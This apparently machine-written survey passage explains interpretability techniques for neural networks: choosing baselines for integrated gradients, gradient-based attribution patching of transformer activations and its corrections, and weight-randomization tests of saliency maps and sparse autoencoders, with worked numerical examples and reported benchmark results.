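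One criterion is that the model's output at the baseline should be close to zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured this output for texts consisting only of mask or padding tokens. With a single token, the output was 1.36 for masks and 1.40 for padding. With 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, which favours masks for longer texts. But a text with equally strong evidence on both sides could also produce an output near zero, so meeting this criterion does not show that a baseline contains no evidence.

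*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zeros, masks, padding and an average embedding as baselines for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. The choice made little difference to how far the output fell without the highest-ranked tokens, or to how well those tokens alone preserved it. Zeros did slightly better overall.

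This reassuring result may not carry over to models that generate text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that with a baseline of zeros, points close to the baseline are unlike anything in a large language model's training, and the gradients there are so large that they dominate the integral. The earliest tokens got far too much weight, and in one example the map obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most. The gradients are probably large because language models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before most of their calculations, and the same small change shifts the direction of a very short vector much more than that of a long one. If so, evenly spaced points on the path will also miss part of the steepest stretch, so a completeness check is worthwhile.

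*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models generating text word by word have no proper baseline, because training never teaches them to read zeros or padding as missing information. The model it describes instead learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so a mask does represent missing information. Masks are the best-motivated baseline for text so far, but they address only the start of the path, because the model is not trained on the blends of mask and word embeddings that follow.

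Using real tokens as baselines brings back the blind spot for inputs that match the baseline. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients inside the layers of a transformer, tries the vector of the token under study as the baseline for all the other tokens. The token's contribution to itself is then exactly zero, so the method has to estimate it another way.

### Choosing a baseline with an occlusion test

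One way to choose among baselines that seem reasonable is to compare their maps in an occlusion test. Sturmfels and colleagues did this on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with either the average colour or a blurred copy and measuring how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring. In another version, they covered a box around the map's centre of mass, and all the baselines did about the same, only slightly better than random noise. The researchers suggest this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

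The good result for blurring on a blurring test is no surprise. In a linear model, a pixel's attribution is exactly the fall in output when the test replaces the pixel with its baseline value. Whoever chooses the replacement has therefore already chosen the winner. Take the weights (2, 1) and the input (0.3, 0.9):

| What the test does to a pixel | Change for pixel 1 | Change for pixel 2 | Map with the same proportions |
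|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with black | −0.6 | −0.9 | Integrated gradients, black baseline |
| Replaces it with the training average, (0.1, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.1 | Integrated gradients, average baseline |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 | +1 on average | +0.5 on average | Plain gradient |

Pixel 2 matters more in the first test and pixel 1 in the other two. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem for all linear models. When a test replaces features with zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods. When it adds uniform noise, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The second part needs a correction if the noise is always positive. Such noise raises the output wherever a weight is positive, so the reverse order would score best on a test that rewards a fall in output. With either kind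 of noise, the best order depends only on the weights, not on the input.

Deep networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and found that their ranking in the deletion test depended considerably on what replaced the deleted pixels. Restoring pixels to an empty image gave a steadier ranking, but 80 per cent of the methods' scores came from images that looked very unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues also found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed the most information, measured by the drop in the logits, produced the least natural images.

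The evidence for expected gradients has a similar weakness. Erion and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients on 18 benchmarks, and it did better on 17, mostly by small margins such as 3.73 against 3.67. The benchmarks hide features by replacing them with averages, resampled values or estimates from the other features. These replacements come from the data, as do the baselines of expected gradients. The benchmarks also use the same synthetic data, so the 17 wins are weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be.

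One way to avoid this circularity is to derive a neutral input from the network itself. Tan searches for the input that makes the class probabilities as equal as possible, and Picard and colleagues generate an image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero. Neither baseline depends on the photograph being explained, so the photograph's outlines can't leak into it. But many inputs can be equally neutral. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of x₁ − x₂, it favors neither class at (0, 0) or (1, 1). For the input (1, 0), the first baseline gives the attributions (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1).

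It is better to choose the baseline based on the comparison that the user cares about. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the question clear. Its example is the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables get little importance near the centre of the system's range. That correctly answers why the prediction differs from the one for the average state, but it doesn't mean that the variables have no effect there. The average state may also never occur, in which case the network's output for it means little.

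A doctor who wants to know why a patient's scan scored higher than last year's can use last year's scan as the baseline if the two scans are aligned. The attributions then sum to the increase in score, although the blends of the two scans along the path may still be unlike anything in the training data.

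## Attribution patching of a model's internal activations

Researchers who study language models often compare two prompts to find which internal parts of the model account for the difference in its output. They can test this directly by swapping activations between the prompts and rerunning the model. In a large model this takes too many runs, so researchers use gradients to estimate the result instead.

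### Swapping activations between two prompts

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, small networks called MLPs process each position separately, and both add their output to the residual stream. Activation patching takes one component's output on one prompt, inserts it into a run on another prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the change in a chosen metric.

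Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) gives an example with GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda ran the model on the corrupted prompt and replaced the residual stream with its clean value at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, this restored the answer "Mary" only at the position of the name before "gave". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

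The swap also works in the other direction, with corrupted activations inserted into a clean run. The two versions can find different components. Suppose two heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later unit combines them:

| Effect of patching one head | Later unit needs either head | Later unit needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value into the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
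| Corrupted value into the clean run | 0 | −1 |

Inserting clean values shows which single activations are enough to restore the behaviour, and inserting corrupted values shows which ones the behaviour can't do without. Neither version finds the heads in both columns. Occlusion tests have the same problem when a classifier can recognise a cat by either ear, because covering one ear leaves the other visible.

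Every swap needs its own forward pass, so testing every activation or connection separately can take a very large number of passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components.

### One gradient for every component

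Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and M(a) the metric as a function of this activation, with the rest of the input held fixed. The true effect of the patch is:

effect = M(a′) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, so:

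estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, taken at a

One forward pass on each prompt supplies a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass from the metric supplies every gradient. What remains is a multiplication and a sum per component. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position. (Nanda inserts clean values into the corrupted run and therefore takes the gradient there.)

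The formula is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to a hidden activation. Researchers had used the same product for years to prune networks, which means making them smaller by removing units. Removing a unit means setting a′ to zero, so the estimated change in M is −a · ∂M/∂a. Kramár et al. trace such estimates to papers by Figurnov et al. (2016), Molchanov et al. (2017), and Michel et al. (2019).

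Because the estimate is linear, the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, since a later head's activation partly depends on an earlier one's. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for the whole residual stream, where the swap changes much more at once. He recommended using it to generate hypotheses to test with more rigorous methods.

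### Where the straight line fails

Suppose the output is a sigmoid of one activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.5, so the true effect is −0.498. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as −6 · 0.0025, or −0.015. This estimate makes a component that accounts for half the output look irrelevant. Integrated gradients was designed to handle this kind of saturation.

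An attention head compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from each of the others, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. If only one key changes, the softmax is a sigmoid of the match between that key and the query, which flattens at both ends. The gradients for a head's queries and keys are therefore close to zero when it attends almost entirely to one token. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B far down the list.

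Their repair recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

estimated effect of a query = (patched weights − clean weights) · ∂M/∂weights

In the sigmoid example, this gives the exact answer, because the curved step is no longer part of the estimate. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.7, for a total of 0.3. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −2, a modest error, the estimated total is zero. To break up such cancellations, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only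 one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking any other gives 0, and their formula divides the sum by 11 to get 0.18. That is still inaccurate, but it returns the component to the list of candidates.

The evidence that cancellation causes the misses is mixed. In one experiment, the direct effects for the three worst misses that this step corrected were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third component had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between two indirect effects.

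The combined method is called AtP*. Both of its changes aim to reduce false negatives, because a user can catch false positives by patching the top-ranked components. Kramár and colleagues therefore measured how many forward passes it takes to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat several ways of patching components in groups, and AtP* did better still. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts.

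No estimate is guaranteed to find every important component, so the researchers added a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the components not ranked at the top, compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component, and compute an upper bound on the largest effect missed. This bound assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

### From components to circuits

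A circuit is the small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour, including the connections between components, called edges. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored edges instead of components. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient at v's input. They kept the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

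They compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an automated method that removes edges one by one if patching them makes little difference. They judged both methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand for three tasks, including the one with John and Mary. Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges best on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on the third.

That result is surprising for an approximation, because in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. The right edges can still rank near the top when the estimated sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the standard was also imperfect, because people may have missed parts of the circuits.

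Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested the circuits directly. They ran the model on the clean prompt, replaced every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value, and checked how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (metric with circuit − metric on corrupted prompt) / (metric on clean prompt − metric on corrupted prompt)

By this measure, edge attribution patching sometimes failed badly. For subject-verb agreement, its circuits in GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The ranking had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which this behaviour needs. Many of the selected heads had no incoming edge in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input and were removed, which left the circuits with 100 and 200 edges empty.

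Hanna and colleagues therefore replaced the single gradient with an average over blends of the two prompts:

score of edge (u, v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · average gradient at v's input

They average the gradient over five blends of the token embeddings. This also solves a problem with a popular metric, the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates that no patch has any effect. On a blended input, the gradient is usually not zero.

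When both methods used the task's own metric, circuits from averaged gradients were at least as faithful as those from single gradients on all six tasks. For matching capitals to countries, their faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On the task with two names, however, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods with this metric, while the faithfulness of circuits from exact patching scores soon exceeded 0.8.

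Averaging the gradients along the path didn't consistently reduce the error of individual scores, probably in part because the path runs through the embeddings, so all the activations change together. Completeness then holds for the whole prompt but not for a patch to a single edge, and adding steps won't make an edge's score equal the true effect of patching it. A method by Marks and colleagues interpolates the component's own activations instead. Hanna and colleagues report that this method takes longer in deeper models and performs about as well as interpolating the embeddings.

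Higher faithfulness can also be misleading. On the task of naming a word's category, averaged gradients with the KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, which even exact patching scores did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that this circuit may have left out components that lower the model's performance, which are also part of the mechanism even though a circuit can score well without them.

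### Changing the backward pass again

Relevance patching keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, get this coefficient by treating parts of the clean run as constants during the backward pass:

| Part of the model | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
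| Normalisation | The size by which it divides the vector |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | The factor Φ(x) in x · Φ(x) |
| Multiplicative gate | Half of the product |

For example, if the input to a GELU falls from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.95. The GELU rule gives exactly this change because Φ(2) is the slope of the line from the origin to the clean point. The true gradient gives 2.17. If the input falls from 2 to −2, the output falls by 2.0, but the rule estimates 3.9 and the gradient 4.3. The rule works best when the corrupted value is close to zero.

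Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models from four families on 100 pairs of prompts with two names swapped. They correlated each method's scores with the true effects of patching. Relevance patching did better than attribution patching throughout, most clearly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with relevance patching. A single extreme value can dominate this kind of correlation, so the 0.006 doesn't necessarily mean that attribution patching misjudged every MLP.

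Like relevance patching, guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, which drops negative contributions, alter the backward pass, and both failed the randomization test of the later layers. Relevance patching's basic rule for weighted sums keeps negative contributions, although an optional variant favours positive ones. More importantly, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues could compare their scores with measured effects.

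Relevance patching holds the attention weights constant, so it gives a score of zero to any component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. AtP* recomputes these weights, which means the two fixes suit different components.

### Benchmark results and remaining errors

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods for finding circuits on shared tasks, including the task with two names, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. Their models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, plus one they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarised the curve in two ways:

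- The performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better.
- The distance from the model is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 does the task better than the whole model, perhaps because it leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. This improves the first score and worsens the second. Having separate scores lets the benchmark distinguish between finding the components that help the model and finding all the components it uses. The result for word categories is harder to interpret because it mixes the two.

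Attribution-based methods and methods that use optimisation to learn which components to keep performed best. This is good evidence that gradients are useful for selecting components. It doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate, because a circuit depends only on which edges are included.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the accuracy of the scores. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of true effects. Attribution patching's error was between 7 and 69 per cent across 14 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, and the estimate was 4.4 times too small. Even so, 95 per cent of the 20 most important heads were also in the estimated top 20.

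They traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the activation function at the patched neuron hardly predicted the error, and a correction based on that local curvature did worse than no correction. Their own correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ dᵀHd, where d is now the change in activation and H holds the second derivatives of the metric.

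This needs one more backward pass per component. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and recompute both terms at each. Here is what these corrections do to the sigmoid example:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.498 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the clean value 6 | −0.015 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the corrupted value 0 | −1.5 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.059 |
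| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.488 |
| Average of five gradients, at 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 | −0.349 |
| Average of five gradients, at 0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2 and 5.4 | −0.498 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the gradients come from the end or the middle of each step, which can matter as much as the choice of method.

In real models, the corrections helped a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The errors in per cent were:

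| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, two names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

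The last three rows are puzzling. Zhang and Wang's version of integrated gradients follows the patched component's own activation, so by completeness its estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Yet for Pythia-410M and the two names, the error was about 18 per cent with 35 steps, no lower than with 10. Zhang and Wang attribute the error in this case to unusually large changes in activation. Those changes explain why a single second-order step overshoots, but not why more steps stop reducing the error. The estimates and the reference measurements may not describe exactly the same patch, in which case attribution patching's own error on these tasks is also uncertain.

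A score may be unreliable when the second-order term is large relative to the first-order term. Zhang and Wang recommend treating a score as suspect when this ratio exceeds 0.3, and in the sigmoid example it is about 3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

Exact patching of a few components can also correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the components they haven't patched. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, they add 0.2 to every other estimate. On Gemma-2 9B, this lowered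 the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For factual questions, corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error of the average effects on new prompts by 75 to 79 per cent.

### An estimate with a right answer

Attribution patching predicts the result of a specific intervention, so anyone with access to the model can check its scores by carrying out that intervention. A saliency map of a photograph can't be checked this way because nobody knows the correct scores. Syed and colleagues compared their attribution patching scores with the results of the actual interventions and found that the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance. A user who needs certainty about ten attention heads can patch those ten directly.

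The second, corrupted prompt also determines the baseline for each component, which is the component's value on that prompt. A component with the same value on both prompts correctly scores zero, since swapping equal values changes nothing. Mueller and colleagues mention the further advantage that a patched component only takes values it produces on some input. Grey patches in a photograph don't have this property.

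A difference between two logits also avoids the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in maps of single logits.

These advantages depend on running the checks. Without them, the scores are still only gradients at one point, and the list can miss an important component, as in the sigmoid example. Checking only the highest-scoring components won't reveal the omission.

### What the prompts and the metric decide

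Each patched value is realistic on its own but may not fit with the model's other activations. After a patch, one head can carry the information that Mary gave the bag while the rest of the model has processed a sentence in which John did. A faithfulness test goes further and corrupts almost every edge at once. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks instead of one score because the result depends on whether the test replaces the other components with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. This choice can also reverse the ranking of methods.

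Later components can also compensate for a patch. If a second head takes over when the first loses its information, patching the first has little effect, even though the model used it in the original run. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their reference measurements give less weight to such components. Even a perfect estimate of the patching effect would therefore underweight them.

The pair of prompts determines which behaviour the experiment tests. *how to think about activation patching*, an excerpt from Nanda's post, describes a model as a very large number of circuits, many of them active on any one input. Swapping John for Mary isolates the circuits that track who gave the bag. The circuits that detect that the next word should be a name do the same thing on both prompts, so patching attributes nothing to them, even though the model couldn't answer without them. Mueller and colleagues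 point out that if the corrupted prompt contains a random third name, the task becomes preferring the right name over a random one.

The choice of metric has a similar effect. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally does not change their difference, but it raises the probability of "Mary" by taking probability from all other words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) studies how the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt affect results, because researchers had reached little consensus on either. The practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also warns of pitfalls in choosing a metric.

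Averaging over many prompt pairs makes a result less dependent on any one pair, but it can hide components that matter only occasionally. Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded to one particular name. If a component has an effect of 2 on one pair in 20 and none on the others, its average effect is 0.1, so it ranks below a component with an effect of 0.2 on every pair.

Even an exact result does not show what the model computes. In Nanda's example, the information about the second name moves to the last position around layers 7 and 8. Other research on GPT-2 small suggests that the model first detects that "John" has occurred twice and then passes that fact along. But the patching results would have looked the same if the model had passed along the name itself and compared it with the earlier names at the end.

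## Randomized networks as controls in later interpretability work

Researchers still ran the weight randomization test in 2026, on networks that classify leaf diseases, analyze medical scans and forecast the weather. They randomize different layers and compare the maps in different ways, so a "pass" means different things in different papers.

### Leaf diseases and a useless classifier

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, to sort photographs of leaves into 38 healthy and diseased classes. It was right on 99.4 per cent of the test images. They then randomized it from the output down and computed the Spearman correlation between the maps before and after for 40 photographs of apple leaves:

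| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The four blocks below as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad "partly fails" because the structure of the image determines much of its map, whatever the classifier has learned. This is only half right, because the correlation falls to 0.26 when the whole network is random, and it would stay high if the image alone determined the map. The SmoothGrad map evidently depends on the learned features in the middle of the network, and much less on how the classifier uses those features to predict a disease. The corrected finding about guided backpropagation was similar. The researchers used absolute gradients, and the loss of sign probably adds to the effect.

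The same paper contains a better yardstick for these correlations. Saini and Manikandan also trained networks by federated learning, in which five simulated farms train copies of a network on their own photographs and a server averages the weights. Four of these networks, with accuracies above 98 per cent, had their maps compared with those of the original network:

| Compared with the original network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
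|---|---|---|
| Other well-trained networks | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| The same network with a random classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |

The original network's SmoothGrad maps correlate more strongly with those of its own randomized copy, which is useless as a classifier, than with those of other networks that recognise the diseases. The comparison is rough because the first row uses 380 images from all the classes, and separately trained networks differ in every layer. Still, of the two correlations, only Grad-CAM's separates a working classifier from a random one here.

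The researchers qualify their other claims in light of this result. SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 61 to 64 per cent of the images, about twice as often as Grad-CAM's. But they caution that lesions stand out in colour and texture, so a method that mostly reflects the image itself would highlight them too.

### A cosine of 0.963 between unrelated maps

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) describes a small transformer for medical images that produces its own saliency map. The model divides an image into 196 patches, averages their evidence for a class to get the logit, and applies a softmax to the same evidence to get a map of positive values. Angelakis compared maps of 28 images before and after randomizing all the weights, using this method and several others. If two maps are unrelated, their highest-ranked tenths of patches should overlap by about 0.10.

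| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the image | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The model's own map fails badly by cosine similarity and passes by overlap. The cosine is misleading because maps with only positive values always have something in common, namely their average. If the patch scores in two unrelated maps have a standard deviation of v times their mean, then:

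expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + v²)

With v = 0.2, this gives 0.96. The cosine can be high even when two maps rank their patches in opposite order. For example, the maps (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) have a cosine of 0.92.

Angelakis recognises that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth positive maps, but relies on it elsewhere. The paper calls integrated gradients the most sensitive method on all four of its measures, but this is true on only two, the cosine and a divergence score. When measured by overlap, integrated gradients kept more of its top patches than any other method in the table. The paper also treats Gradient Attention Rollout's good results in occlusion tests with caution because the method's cosine stayed near 1, even though its rankings changed almost completely.

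More useful is a second comparison in the same paper, in which the maps ought to stay the same. Angelakis converted the networks to eight-bit integer weights, which left 99.98 per cent of the predictions unchanged:

| Change to the network | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to eight-bit integers | 0.99996 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |

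Overlap differs between a working network and one that doesn't work by most of its scale, while the cosine differs by less than a twentieth of its scale. Few experiments with saliency maps include both ends of the scale, although an equivalent network is easy to make.

### Easier and harder versions

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version that re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and measures the change in the map as:

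change = 1 − |correlation between the two maps|

Because the test uses the absolute value of the correlation, it measures no change when every score in a map reverses its sign and the correlation is −1. Randomizing ten layers also damages some networks more than others, since ten layers are a fifth of a ResNet-50 but less than a tenth of even the smallest standard DenseNet. This matters because the paper compares models of different sizes.

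For weather models, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomizes all the weights at once. It compares the trained model with five random ones, using the Pearson correlation of the attributions and the Kendall correlation of their rankings. Using several random models is better than using one, since a single draw can give a lucky result. The paper recommends gradient times input as a fast method, partly because its attributions changed about as much as those of integrated gradients. But randomizing all the weights is the easiest version of the test to pass. Even guided backpropagation maps change once the early layers are random, so this version could not have detected the best-known failure.

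### Passes that count as evidence

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, put much more weight on passing the randomization test. They built a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.5 per cent accuracy, and explained it with Grad-CAM. When they randomized the classifier and the final stage, the maps looked almost uniform by eye. They concluded that the maps focus on the leaf because of the learned weights, not because of edges in the picture.

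That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the highlighted tissue drove the prediction. The paper's occlusion tests gave mixed results. Removing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM or a variant of it produced an area under the confidence curve of 0.34 to 0.36, which is worse than the 0.225 from removing them at random, because lower is better in this test. The maps did better than a random order when pixels were restored to a blurred image, with areas of about 0.93 against 0.90.

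Mandal and colleagues attribute the poor deletion result to leaves that fill most of the frame, so plenty of evidence remains after a compact region is removed. The shape of the removed area may matter too. Random removal leaves speckles all over the picture, and this network is sensitive to noise. Heavy noise cut its accuracy to 20 per cent, while heavy blur cut it only to 64 per cent. Either explanation could account for the poor result even if the maps are sound, but the result still doesn't support the maps. The researchers consider restoring pixels a more informative test for such pictures, though this judgement is less convincing if they made it after seeing the results.

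The paper includes Grad-CAM maps of five misclassified pictures, for both the correct class and the predicted one. In each picture, both maps highlight the same leaf. This fits the researchers' view that the network uses the right part of the picture but confuses similar symptoms. It also means a farmer can learn little from a highlighted leaf about which disease the network detected. Randomizing the weights can't reveal this limitation when the random network's map is uniform.

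*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) supports its new attribution method with a cascading randomization test on one photograph of a sea lion. The object disappears from the map first, then the edges, leaving only noise. This order makes sense, because the early filters keep their learned weights longest. The result is good evidence that the method is not purely an edge detector, which would have kept the edges to the end. But the test uses only one picture and no similarity score, so a reader can't tell how typical the result is.

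### Sensitive calculations, similar maps

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with exact outlines of the objects. On a vision transformer, the maps from one form of LRP changed less than those from any other method when the whole network was randomized, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between the original and randomized maps. This form of LRP still did better than the plain gradient at finding pixels that matter to the output, scoring 6.97 against 8.08 in an occlusion test where lower scores are better.

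*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) also used ImageNet-S. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation placed 63 per cent of its attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 55 per cent for integrated gradients and 43 per cent for random maps. This agrees with earlier evidence that guided backpropagation locates objects well.

Instead of comparing maps, *Playing the Network Backward* proposes to compare the backward calculations that produce them. It describes a backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input. If p and q are the probabilities of the same path in two networks, the Hellinger distance between the networks is:

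H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q)), summed over all paths

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the networks have no path in common. In the cascade, H rose with the first randomized layer and levelled off near the value for fully random networks, even where the maps kept some structure. So the calculation had changed, but adding up the paths into one score per pixel hid the change.

This diagnosis is useful, but H has its own bias. Renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, changes none of its outputs or gradients, yet H can be close to 1 because the paths now run through units with different numbers. Two networks trained from different random starting weights might therefore be as far apart as a trained network and a random one. A large H after randomization mainly confirms that the weights are different, which the experimenter already knew. H is more reliable within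 a single network. The paper reports that, on every architecture, H separates pairs of images from the same class from pairs of different classes for at least one of its two kinds of path distribution.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random networks are also a control for methods that produce no map. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

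a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, with most fᵢ equal to zero

Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are the learned directions, and each fᵢ is how active dᵢ is. Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. Researchers call the dictionary entries latents or features, and hope that each stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or the names of rivers.

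Because a dictionary can have many thousands of latents, researchers often use a language model to evaluate them. The model reads passages in which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and then uses that description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activity.

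An early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), included a control for this score. A description might fit only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, so the researchers recomputed the scores on randomly selected passages. This control addresses the choice of text, but it can't show whether the language model had to learn anything for its latents to be describable.

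*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of trained transformers with ones trained on randomized versions, for example with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. The comparison covers a wide range of sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and several ways of randomizing them. In many settings, the auto-interpretability scores and reconstruction measures were similar for trained and random models.

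A likely reason is that a random transformer still receives real text as input. Its layers scramble the vector for the word "river" but don't erase it, so the activations at "river" still differ from those at other words. A sparse autoencoder can assign a latent to these activations. The description "active on the word river" is then correct and scores highly, but the information it describes was already in the input. Random convolutional filters similarly preserve enough information about a handwritten digit to classify it.

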